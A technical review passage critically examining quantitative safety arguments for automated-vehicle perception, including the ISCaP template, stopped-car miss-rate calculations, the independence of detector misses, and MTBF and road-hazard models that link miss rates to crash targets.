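The top claim in ISCaP sets an upper limit on the probability that the vehicle crashes in a randomly chosen frame of driving because of an error by the perception component. ISCaP assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed, then divides the claim in four steps.

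The first step divides it by hazardous misperception pattern. A pattern pairs a driving scenario with all the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In the stopped-car example, the scenario is the approach to the car, and the sequences are those with at least 14 missed frames. Another pattern might involve a vehicle that misjudges the speed of an oncoming car while waiting to turn left.

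P(crash) = P(crash outside all patterns) + sum over patterns of P(crash and pattern)

The sum is correct only if the patterns don't overlap. Where two do, the analysts make a third pattern for the overlap. A developer can then allow more risk in one pattern by requiring less risk in another, as long as the total stays within the top limit.

Salay and colleagues suggest basing the first term, the residual, on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios. The catalogue covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the other 0.6% could serve as a starting point. They state that this assumes data on human crashes apply to automated vehicles. That assumption is doubtful, since unusual paintwork rarely stops a human driver from recognising a lorry but might stop an AI perception system. The share of human crashes would also have to be converted into a rate per frame.

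The second step divides each pattern into the three factors of the harm rate:

P(crash and pattern) = P(crash | scenario and misses) × P(misses | scenario) × P(scenario)

The vertical bar means "given". The argument needs a separate claim that the list of harmful sequences is complete, because the product would be too low if a shorter sequence could also cause a crash. Engineers can support that claim with fault trees, or by simulating the scenario and checking that every crash contains one of the listed sequences.

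Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe how to find these sequences for the same kind of scenario. They first ask what vehicle behaviour would make a crash unavoidable, such as how long a pause in braking or how weak a braking force. They then work backwards through the planner and tracker to the least demanding condition on the detector's errors that could produce this behaviour. Where the exact condition is too complicated, they use a broader one that includes some harmless sequences. This raises the estimated risk but never leaves out a dangerous sequence.

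The third step divides the misperception rate by what ISCaP calls perception-only conditions, which affect how often the detector errs but not how the vehicle has to drive:

P(misses | scenario) = sum over conditions of P(misses | scenario and condition) × P(condition | scenario)

Czarnecki and Kuwajima classify the colour of the stopped car as a condition that changes the camera image but not whether late braking ends in a crash. Road friction is the reverse. Rain can affect both. Salay and colleagues note that poor visibility from rain is probably more common when the road is slippery, so analysts can't simply use a weather bureau's figure for how often it rains in every scenario.

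In the last step, the analysts use a formula, called a "linking expression", to relate sequences of misses to misses in single frames, which testers can measure. The formula may differ between conditions. In the left-turn example, rain might displace the oncoming car's measured position independently in each frame, while a reflective surface would displace it in all of them.

The frame test counts only errors that belong to the pattern. For the stopped car, these are misses of the car directly ahead, so a pedestrian missed on the pavement does not count. When developers retrain the detector, they repeat the frame tests and redo the calculation, but the rest of the argument stays the same as long as the tracker, the planner and the brakes do not change. This is useful because the detector changes often.

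### The stopped car in numbers

In the case study, gentle braking from 40 km/h takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. Salay and colleagues count any approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, however the misses are grouped. They consider one special condition, a crowded scene with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expect more misses there.

If misses are independent and each frame has miss rate p, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

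sum from k = 14 to 55 of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. To estimate p, the researchers selected KITTI frames with a car directly ahead, whether it was moving or not, and counted how often PointPillars missed it. They then took the upper end of a 99% confidence interval.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
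| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution per approach | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so one frame in 450 (0.0022) ends such an approach. With the crash factor set to 1, the bound is

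1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame

At 36,000 frames an hour, this is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in roughly 125 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash every 5,000 km, or about 320 per million miles. The sample claim quoted at the start of the paper allowed 89 per million miles for crashes of every kind. The 320 figure is an upper bound for a research detector, calculated with mostly cautious assumptions, so it doesn't predict how often such a vehicle would crash, but it shows that the published evidence falls well short of supporting the sample claim, even for this one scenario. Salay and colleagues leave the residual term blank.

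Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, and the paper identifies them as the dominant contribution. Yet the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in crowds than elsewhere. The upper bound for crowds is high because it comes from only 67 frames. If the same 4.5% miss rate had come from 1,479 frames, the upper bound would have been 5.9% and the probability of 14 misses about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 800 times lower. A developer would therefore do better to collect more crowded frames before deciding whether to retrain the detector on crowds.

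Small differences in the miss rate p have a large effect because the sum raises p to the 14th power or higher. At the measured rate of 5.2%, the probability of 14 misses in an uncrowded scene is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. At the upper bound of 6.7%, it is 19 times higher. Changing the tracker has an even larger effect, even with the same detector. If the tracker dropped the car after three misses, so that eight were enough for a crash, the probability at the upper bound would be about 2.9%, or 2,500 times the published value.

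### Misses that come in runs

The formula is valid only if a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. If that were true, this vehicle would almost never hit a stopped car. The tracker loses the car only after nine consecutive misses, and with independent misses at a rate of 6.7%, nine in a row would occur in about one approach out of 800 million. The published probability for uncrowded scenes is higher, at one in 87,000, because ISCaP also counts approaches in which the 14 misses are scattered and the tracker never loses the car.

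Counting scattered misses as crashes is very cautious, and makes the bound at least 9,000 times too high if the frames are independent. If they aren't, the very optimistic assumption of independence lowers the bound by an unknown factor. The calculation doesn't show which effect is larger, so calling the result an upper bound is justified only for cars whose misses are independent from frame to frame.

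Salay and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusions. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it in every later frame. They propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars, without working one out.

A very small share of unusual cars is enough to change the result. If one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises, perhaps a flatbed trailer or a car with a mattress on its roof, every approach to such a car has 55 misses. This adds 10⁻³ to the probability per approach, which is 87 times the 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ calculated for uncrowded scenes. The table shows how different shares of such cars would change the published total, assuming 80 approaches an hour as in the case study.

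| Cars never detected | Crashes per approach | One crash in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 125 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 63 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 | 11 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0101 | 1.2 hours |

Cars that the detector misses throughout an approach would barely change the result of the frame test. If they make up one car in 1,000, they raise the miss rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and the study's 1,546 frames would include one or two of them. They also couldn't be told apart from cars missed in only some frames, because the test scored each frame separately and didn't record whether the misses fell on the same cars. To be 95% confident that fewer than one car in 1,000 goes undetected throughout an approach, a tester has to run the detector on approaches to about 3,000 different cars and find that it detects each one at least once.

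The formula can also fail when the detector sees the difficult cars in most frames. Suppose that one car in ten is difficult and the detector misses it with a probability of 30% per frame, compared with about 4% for the other cars. The average miss rate is still 6.7%, and the misses within each approach are independent. But about 80% of the approaches to a difficult car contain 14 or more misses, so 8% of all approaches count as crashes under ISCaP's rule. Applying the formula to an average is safe when the miss rate varies within an approach, for instance because distant cars are harder to detect, but not when it varies from one car to the next.

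Vaicenavicius and colleagues guard against the extreme case, in which the detector either detects a car in every frame or never detects it. If this applied here, the bounds on the frame miss rate would also be the bounds on the chance of missing a car throughout an approach, and the vehicle could have up to 5.6 crashes an hour. No one would expect so many from a working detector, but the same 1,546 frames are compatible with 0.008 crashes an hour or with 700 times as many, depending on an assumption that the study didn't test.

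Some evidence from real detectors suggests that misses persist. Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that a detector given nearly the same input twice will probably make the same mistake twice. In one KITTI recording, a lidar detector stopped detecting a distant car for three frames. Motro and Ghosh think the likely causes were the car's distance and black surfaces that absorbed the laser light, neither of which changes much in a fraction of a second.

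They also show that assuming independence can impair the vehicle's own tracking. Suppose a tracker assigns a 99.9% probability to a car being present and treats each miss as independent, with a probability of 5%. After three misses, it puts the probability that the car is there at only 11%. A tracker that allows for persistent misses still puts it at 87.5%, and so is less likely to drop a car that the detector will soon find again.

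In tests on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles, allowing for persistent misses raised a standard tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 for a simple lidar detector, but only from 86.4 to 86.6 for a strong one. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the strong detector had few unexpected misses left, since their tracker already accounted for hidden cars. The small gain doesn't show that the remaining misses were independent, because a test with so few vehicles would probably not have included a car of the one-in-1,000 kind.

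*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also found, in simulations, that the length of runs of missed detections affected collisions far more than the overall detection frequency did.

Testers could avoid the formula by counting the approaches that contain a harmful run of misses. Showing directly that fewer than one approach in 10,000 contains such a run takes about 30,000 approaches without one. At 80 approaches an hour, that is 375 hours of driving, which a developer with a few test vehicles could manage. The formula gives a similar figure from only 1,546 frames, but only if misses are assumed to be independent. For a target a thousand times stricter, the direct count would take 375,000 hours, and a developer would again have to assume something about how misses cluster.

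### The remaining assumptions

The 4.5% miss rate for crowded scenes comes from only three misses in 67 frames. Salay and colleagues calculate the upper bound with a normal distribution, which is a common approximation for samples of more than 30 observations but a poor one when the sample contains only three misses. At the same 99% confidence level, the exact binomial method gives an upper bound of about 15.4% instead of 11.0%.

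The difference of four percentage points raises the probability of 14 misses about eighteenfold, from 0.00206 to about 0.037. The crowded scenes then contribute 1.6 × 10⁻³ per approach, and the overall bound rises to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per frame. That is one crash in about eight hours instead of one in 125 hours. This calculation treats the 67 frames as independent samples, so if several of them show the same traffic jam, the correct bound is even higher.

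The share of crowded scenes also needs correcting, though the effect is smaller. In the template, this is the share of approaches to a stopped car that are crowded, but the case study uses the share among all KITTI test frames, which was 3.5% with an upper bound of 4.3%. Among frames with a car ahead, 67 of 1,546 (4.3%) were crowded, which already matches that upper bound before any allowance for sampling error. The same kind of allowance would raise the bound to about 5.7% and the contribution from crowded scenes by a third.

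Several other choices are conservative. The exposure factor is based on a stopped car at every intersection. City drivers meet fewer, so a factor taken from traffic recordings would be proportionally lower. If the vehicle met two stopped cars an hour instead of 80, the published bound would be one crash in about 5,000 hours. The calculation also assumes every approach starts at the speed limit. Slower approaches take fewer frames, leaving less time for 14 misses. Finally, the crash factor of 1 means that the stopped car never moves off and the vehicle never swerves. Simulations with injected misses could supply a lower value.

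These cautious choices may not make up for the independence assumption. The exposure factor is perhaps ten or 40 times too high, but that margin would shrink by a factor of 11 if one car in 1,000 were undetectable, and by a factor of about 100 if one in 100 were. Whether the margin is enough depends on how common such cars are, and the study has no data on that.

The argument uses three separate 99% confidence intervals, one for the share of crowded scenes and two for the miss rates, but has none for the exposure, the braking analysis or the tracker's behaviour. By the addition rule of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, all three intervals hold at once with at least 97% confidence, provided each was calculated correctly. Salay and colleagues list a more systematic treatment of confidence as future work.

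None of this counts against the template itself. Each factor has its own claim, so a critic can replace one number and recalculate the total, as with the exact bound above, which wouldn't be possible with an overall judgement that the detector is "good enough".

### Model checking with intervals

ISCaP reduces a vehicle's approach to an obstacle to the number of missed frames. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the order of events, so a miss at 60 metres can have different consequences from a miss at 15 metres. It models an automatic emergency braking system as a set of states, and at each step the vehicle moves from one state to another depending on whether the detector reports the obstacle. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the vehicle ever collides.

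Choosing the detection probability for each state is the difficult part. A plain estimate from test data could be too high, and the model checker would then overestimate the vehicle's safety. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore give each probability as an interval and use the model checker to find the worst result for any values within the intervals.

The intervals have to cover two kinds of error. One is sampling error, for which they use confidence intervals. The other arises because each state covers a range of distances, and a detector may find an obstacle more easily at 21 metres than at 29, although the model puts both in the same state. They estimate how much detection varies within a state using logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a probability curve. They prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability, meaning that the vehicle is at least as safe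 as the model indicates.

They tested the method with an artificial detector and with YOLO11, a camera detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. In these tests, their models were conservative but the simpler ones were not. This matters because earlier researchers had often just assumed that their perception models were conservative.

The method doesn't remove the problem of unusual cars. The model's predictions depend only on the current state. If the state records distance and speed but not the kind of obstacle, the model assigns the same range of detection probabilities in the next frame to an obstacle missed ten times as to one just detected. Analysts could add "hard to detect" to the state, much as Motro and Ghosh do in their tracker, but they would then need data on how many obstacles are hard to detect, which the stopped-car study lacked.

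### Learning the conditions from data

Salay and colleagues chose crowding as their special condition because they expected it to cause misses, but their measurements did not support this. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used an algorithm to find the conditions instead. They ran the camera detector YOLOv5 on the 10,000 evaluation images of the BDD100K dataset. For each image, they recorded the weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness and blur, and whether the detector had missed anything.

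Removing images with undefined labels left 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. The algorithm goes through the training images one at a time and groups those taken in similar conditions. Each group has a typical example and a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, the detector is reliable" or "unreliable". The rules are fuzzy, which means an image can belong partly to a group. People can read the rules, and the algorithm can update them when developers retrain the detector.

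The algorithm found ten groups and marked two as unreliable: clear weather on city streets at night with poor visibility, and overcast weather on city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the ODD and specified the rest in a standard format. The daytime group is harder to explain than the night group, and the cause can't be read from the rule. Overcast skies may have coincided with busy streets in this dataset, which the algorithm could not have detected because it had no measure of traffic.

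They then built an ISCaP argument for the stopped car within this ODD. They kept the exposure of 0.0022 and the crash factor of 1, and obtained a misperception rate of 0.232. The bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour, more than 2,000 times Salay and colleagues' figure. They leave it to a human expert to decide whether a bound is acceptable, and suggest further training if it isn't.

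The high figure is weak evidence about the detector, because the calculation skips the linking expression. Salvi and colleagues describe the nine misses that lose the track and the five that follow, but then multiply the single-image miss rate directly by the exposure, as if each approach consisted of one frame. This can underestimate crashes even though it counts a single miss as a crash, because the detector has 55 chances to miss the car in each approach. With a miss rate of 23% per frame, the formula for 14 misses in 55 frames would count about 40% of approaches as crashes, rather than 23%.

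It is also unclear what the 23% in the safety argument measures, because it matches neither miss rate from the validation images within the ODD. The detector missed at least one object in 40% or more of those images, but only about 0.5% of them had a miss that Salvi and colleagues classed as hazardous, meaning a missed car in the region directly ahead.

The rules can also work as a monitor during driving, by rejecting the detector's output when conditions look unreliable. Salvi and colleagues compared their monitor with four others on the validation images within the ODD. The results below show hazardous misses as a share of all images.

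| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses let through | Images rejected without need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others while keeping the system available. It did keep the system available, since it rejected far fewer images unnecessarily, but it didn't catch a single hazardous miss. Salvi and colleagues explain that the ODD already excludes the worst conditions, which leaves little to gain. That can't be the whole explanation, because the neural network caught most of the hazardous misses in the same ODD, though it rejected three images in four to do so.

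The comparison rests on very few events. About 2,285 validation images lay within the ODD, and 0.5% of them is about 11 images. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor, because each hazardous miss is either caught or let through. The totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%, so the monitors may not have been tested on the same images.

A monitor of this kind judges each image by general conditions such as light and weather, so it can't flag an odd-looking car on a clear day. It also doesn't use earlier frames. *TRIM* (2026) addresses this second limitation with a monitor that tracks the internal activity of a lidar detector over several frames, condensed into five statistics per channel, for signs that the detector is missing an object or is about to. The monitor requires no change to the detector, and the paper reports how many false alarms it raises at different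 levels of sensitivity. If misses come in runs, a warning at the third or fourth missed frame would still leave the stopped-car system ten frames to brake.

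## Traffic models: combining miss rates with how often danger arises

The safety argument for the stopped car covers one kind of encounter. To estimate a collision rate for all of a vehicle's driving, engineers also need to know how often it encounters situations where a miss could hurt someone. In traffic models, they estimate this frequency from recordings of real vehicles, combine it with a miss rate, and compare the resulting collision rate with a target. They can also start with the target and calculate the miss rate it allows.

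### Where the target comes from

Recent rules for automated driving let manufacturers set most of the numerical targets. In June, UN News (2026) reported on global rules that require an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft approved in January prescribes no single performance metric and emphasises the safety case. In minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group similarly said that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria.

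The UN version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals is not yet in force. The parties have six months to object, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. Guidance on interpreting the rules is still in draft, with a vote scheduled for March according to GlobalAutoRegs.

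The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for assessing a manufacturer's safety concept and test results. Guidance on these rules from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria. The small-series scheme that opened the market to driverless vehicles in 2022 capped each vehicle type at 1,500 registrations a year, according to a 2026 EU regulation.

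ISO 21448 offers four principles for choosing an acceptance criterion. The new system may have to be at least as good as the one it replaces, cause less harm overall than human drivers, carry a risk as low as reasonably practicable, or stay below a limit derived from natural death rates. But Putze and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't require anyone to quantify risk. They also show that SOTIF, the standard's central term, has no clear meaning because the standard doesn't define "hazardous behaviour".

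In the standard, "hazardous event" can mean either an occurrence at a point in time or a combination of a hazard and a situation, which may last several seconds. Putze and colleagues propose the first reading. The choice affects a rate per hour, because an analyst can count something that lasts several seconds either once or once per frame.

Developers who want a numerical safety target usually start from accident statistics. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) use the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. They count 19,980 crashes with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about one crash every 130,000 hours. To make automated vehicles 10 to 100 times better than human drivers, they set a target MTBF of one to ten million hours.

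Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, use a limit of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, or one in about 1.5 million hours, based on US accident rates. They also quote 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for German motorways. That is about 50 times lower than the rate for human drivers that Oboril and colleagues calculate for the same roads, probably because it counts only deaths. The target for a system "as safe as a human driver" therefore depends on which rate is used.

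A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would drive six million hours a year in total. With an MTBF of a million hours, the fleet would have about six severe crashes a year, compared with about 46 at the human rate for German motorways.

### Dividing the target among incidents

Engineers need to know how many collisions with pedestrians they may accept, and at what speeds, which a single limit on crashes doesn't specify. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a budget that sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injury, moderate injury and death. Other classes can cover events that injure nobody, such as frightening a pedestrian by passing too close.

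They then sort every possible incident into types that don't overlap and leave nothing out. One type might be a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h, and another the same collision at 10 to 70 km/h. Each type contributes to one or more consequence classes, and the contributions to a class must add up to less than its limit:

sum over incident types of (frequency of the type × share of its incidents in the class) < limit for the class

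In their illustration, 70% of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Suppose the norm allows one moderate injury and 0.1 deaths per million hours, and engineers allow two slow collisions per million hours. The slow collisions then cause 0.6 moderate injuries per million hours, which leaves 0.4 for faster collisions. If half of the faster collisions cause moderate injuries and a fifth cause deaths, the injury limit allows 0.8 faster collisions per million hours, but the limit on deaths allows only 0.5. The safety goal for faster collisions is then 0.5 per million hours, provided no other incident type needs part of what the norm allows.

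Warg and colleagues don't propose specific limits, and say that what counts as safe enough is an open question. They also warn that staying within total limits isn't enough. A developer who found children harder to avoid than adults could meet the limit on deaths while allocating all the permitted deaths to children, which hardly anyone would accept.

They replace the conventional hazard analysis mainly because it treats exposure as fixed. Suppose a fault limits a vehicle's braking to 4 m/s². For a human driver, analysts can estimate from ordinary driving how often someone needs to brake harder than that. An automated vehicle that detects the fault can slow down and leave a larger gap, so it will seldom need to brake harder. The safety goals therefore limit incidents on the road and let engineers choose how to meet those limits. To set a limit on misses, engineers still have to work out how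 often a miss leads to an incident.

### From a target to a tolerable miss rate

Oboril and colleagues, from Intel and Mobileye, do this with a product:

collision rate = rate of severe misses × share of driving time in which a miss would cause a collision

A severe miss is one that would keep the vehicle from braking when it should and could cause a collision with severe or fatal injuries. The model also has a term for false alarms, which can make a vehicle brake with traffic close behind. Oboril and colleagues leave this term out of their motorway example because a false alarm would have to last more than a second to matter. They also assume that the planner makes no dangerous errors of its own.

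The share of dangerous time comes from highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. Oboril and colleagues count a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is slowing down. They also count it if the vehicle ahead is accelerating or holding its speed and the follower could reach it within five seconds, allowing for the follower to accelerate at 2 m/s². The results vary with speed:

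| | 80–100 km/h | 100–130 km/h | 130–180 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time | 23.4% | 64.0% | 12.6% |
| Vehicle ahead slowing down | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Close behind a vehicle that is accelerating | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Close behind a vehicle at constant speed | 27.9% | 15.2% | 8.8% |
| Total share of dangerous time | 30.8% | 17.6% | 11.5% |

Weighting each total by the time spent at that speed gives

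0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199

The paper gives this average as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone. Its next sentence gives 19.9% as the share of severe misses that can lead to a collision, and its table of results fits that figure, so 0.176 is evidently a mistake.

For an MTBF of a million hours, the tolerable rate of severe misses is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.199, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is one every 200,000 hours. This allows about five severe misses per collision, because in about four out of five cases nothing is close enough to hit.

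The model reduces the required testing only by a factor of about five. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of severe misses is below 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about 600,000 hours without a severe miss, while directly showing that the system meets the collision target takes three million hours without a collision. The tester also needs reference truth for those 600,000 hours.

Even this fivefold allowance may be too generous. The paper's formula counts a miss as safety-relevant only if the real gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than the safe distance, so multiplying by 0.199 partly discounts for closeness a second time. If every counted miss fell in a dangerous situation, the factor would be 1 and the tolerable rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour. On the other hand, the model counts every severe miss in a dangerous situation as a collision, although many of the gaps classified as dangerous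 are ones that human drivers keep for minutes without incident.

Oboril and colleagues also find highD too small to represent German motorways, because its distribution of speeds still changes noticeably with each recording they add. They note too that the dataset describes human drivers, who may keep shorter gaps than an automated vehicle would.

### From measured misses to a collision rate

Oboril and colleagues needed a miss rate to run the model forwards. They found no public motorway dataset large enough to test perception, so they used 1.4 hours of recordings published by Lyft, the ride-hailing company. They ran PointPillars, the lidar detector from the stopped-car study, and assumed the worst case for speeds, with the vehicle ahead standing still and the automated vehicle driving at the speed limit. The detector had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total.

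The paper divides 17 errors by 5,040 seconds and reports "12.1 errors/second". The unit must be errors per hour, since 17 ÷ 5,040 is 0.0034 per second, or 12.1 per hour. Multiplying this rate by the dangerous share gives about 2.4 collisions an hour, or a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 0.4 hours. Oboril and colleagues stress that they used an academic detector to show how the model works, and that a real vehicle would combine several sensors.

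The 17 frames belong to only three misses, and a vehicle can't have a separate collision with the same car in each frame. Counting the three misses instead of the frames gives 2.1 misses an hour and an MTBF of 2.3 hours, almost six times as long as the frame-based figure. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how long each miss lasts, and plan to include duration in a later version.

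An estimate based on three events also has a wide margin of error. If misses occur at random at a constant rate, observing three gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 8.8 for the expected count.

| What is counted | Misses per hour | MTBF | 95% interval for the MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 frames | 12.1 | 0.4 hours | 0.26 to 0.71 hours |
| 3 events | 2.1 | 2.3 hours | 0.8 to 11.4 hours |

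The interval for frames is too narrow because the 17 frames aren't independent. The two intervals don't overlap. The wider one accounts only for the small number of misses, not for the uncertainty in the traffic data or the mismatch between Lyft's roads and German motorways.

### Hazards that pass and misses that end

A product of two averages has no place for the order of events. A vehicle may overlook a braking car for a second, notice it late and still stop in time, or the car may speed up again before anything happens. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, represent these possibilities as states, with a probability for each move between them:

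1. The vehicle drives normally until a hazard arises. In highD, at 100 to 130 km/h, this happens after 18 seconds on average.
2. The perception system either detects the hazard at once or overlooks it.
3. An overlooked hazard ends in an accident, disappears by itself, or comes to the system's attention late.
4. After a late detection, the vehicle either avoids the accident or doesn't.

The hazards last 4.2 seconds on average, so the vehicle spends about 19% of its time in them. This is close to the MTBF model's 17.6% for the same speeds, as expected, because both use similar definitions and the same recordings.

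The model estimates the probability of at least one accident in 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of nonstop driving. If the system misses one hazard in 10,000 and makes no other errors, the probability is almost 2%, rising to 8% if it misses five in 10,000.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to eight driving states. The vehicle is either at an intersection or between intersections, fast (above 15 m/s, or 54 km/h) or slow, and braking (slowing by at least 2 m/s²) or not braking. Hazards exist only in the four braking states. Accidents at high speed count as serious and those at low speed as minor, which is reasonable only because the model covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles.

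Popov and colleagues estimated how often vehicles move between these states from a private dataset of human driving at up to 80 km/h on multi-lane roads. Some estimates are based on very few observations. The data contain 2,870 changes from fast driving between intersections to braking, but only two from fast driving within an intersection to braking there. Seven of the 56 possible types of change never occurred in the data.

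They then ran five studies. The table shows some of the results after 9,100 hours for the case where errors can occur in all four braking states. "Driving policy" here means the planner and any safety monitor that checks its decisions.

| Errors in the model | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000, perfect policy | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perfect perception, policy failure rate 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | about 2% |
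| Overlooks 1 in 10,000, policy failure rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 1% |
| Overlooks 1 in 10,000, policy failure rate 10⁻⁵ | 1.8% | 3% |

In the last two rows, the failure rate doubles after a late detection, and an accident can also happen before the system notices the hazard. In another study, the policy is perfect unless detection is late, and the accident probabilities are only around 0.01%.

### Does the driving policy dominate?

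Popov and colleagues conclude that the driving policy's reliability has the dominant effect on safety. In their last study, they varied the miss probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the policy's failure rate after a late detection from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The results split into two groups according to how often the policy failed after a timely detection.

The traffic data determine how often hazards arise, but the conclusion also depends on the probabilities that a hazard becomes an accident. Popov and colleagues had no data for these probabilities, so they chose values and varied them within ranges they considered plausible.

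In the simpler 2022 model, the vehicle meets about 1.46 million hazards in 9,100 hours and overlooks one in 10,000, or about 146. The accident probability stays below 2% only because the chosen values imply that about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 leads to an accident (one in 100,000 before the system notices the hazard and one in 10,000 afterwards). By contrast, a policy that fails in one out of a million correctly detected hazards has about 1.46 million chances to fail.

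In general, perception errors cause more accidents than the policy if

probability of overlooking a hazard × probability of an accident after overlooking it > probability that the policy fails after a timely detection

The next table applies this to the 2022 model. The policy causes one accident per million hazards in every row.

| Hazards overlooked | Accidents after an overlooked hazard | Accidents from perception per million hazards |
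|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (chosen value) | 1 in 9,000 (chosen value) | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The policy causes about 90 times as many accidents as perception with the chosen values, but perception causes 100 times as many as the policy with the values in the last row. The last row's values are plausible. Popov and colleagues cite one in 100 as an empirical estimate of how often perception misses an object, and describe their own value as two orders of magnitude better. It also seems possible that one in 100 overlooked hazards leads to an accident when the hazard is a car braking a few seconds ahead.

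The 2025 paper overstates the contrast by putting the accident probabilities in the policy study two orders of magnitude above those in the worst perception case, when 1.2% is only 12 times 0.1%. Popov and colleagues do note that the small effect of joint failures holds for the chosen parameters. By contrast, Oboril and Yu and their colleagues assume that planning errors contribute nothing. None of these studies measured both kinds of error on the same vehicle.

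In the 2022 paper, changing how long the system overlooks a hazard, from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds on average, had no visible effect on safety. The model assigns the same accident probability to short and long delays, so duration could hardly have had an effect. In the stopped-car calculation, by contrast, a few tenths of a second determine whether the vehicle stops in time.

The traffic data show that if the miss probability is the same in every state, overlooked hazards cause the most serious accidents in fast driving between intersections, because most fast braking happens there. Popov and colleagues advise developers to improve perception there first. This is sound advice if misses are equally likely everywhere, but a detector that performs much worse at intersections would need different priorities.

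Popov and colleagues recommend such models mainly for early design, when engineers divide the permitted failures among subsystems. They note that once a fleet has driven enough to give a precise accident rate, the accident count gives a more precise prediction than a model whose many parameters are estimated from the same data.

### Limits for each distance and each detector

The MTBF model sets one limit for all severe misses, although a missed car at 30 metres is usually more dangerous than one at 180. Yu and colleagues set a separate limit for each band of distance, using what they call a Bayesian model. It calculates, for each band, the conditional probability that a miss there would lead to a collision. They took pairs of vehicles from highD that stayed in lane and simulated the rear vehicle overlooking the front one for a set time. The share of pairs that collided gave the probability.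 The limits must satisfy

sum over bands of (miss rate in the band × probability that a miss there leads to a collision) ≤ 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Many combinations of limits satisfy this, so Yu and colleagues chose the one that requires the least total testing. For misses that last one second, the results include:

| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour | One miss in |
|---|---|---|
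| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 hours |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 hours |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

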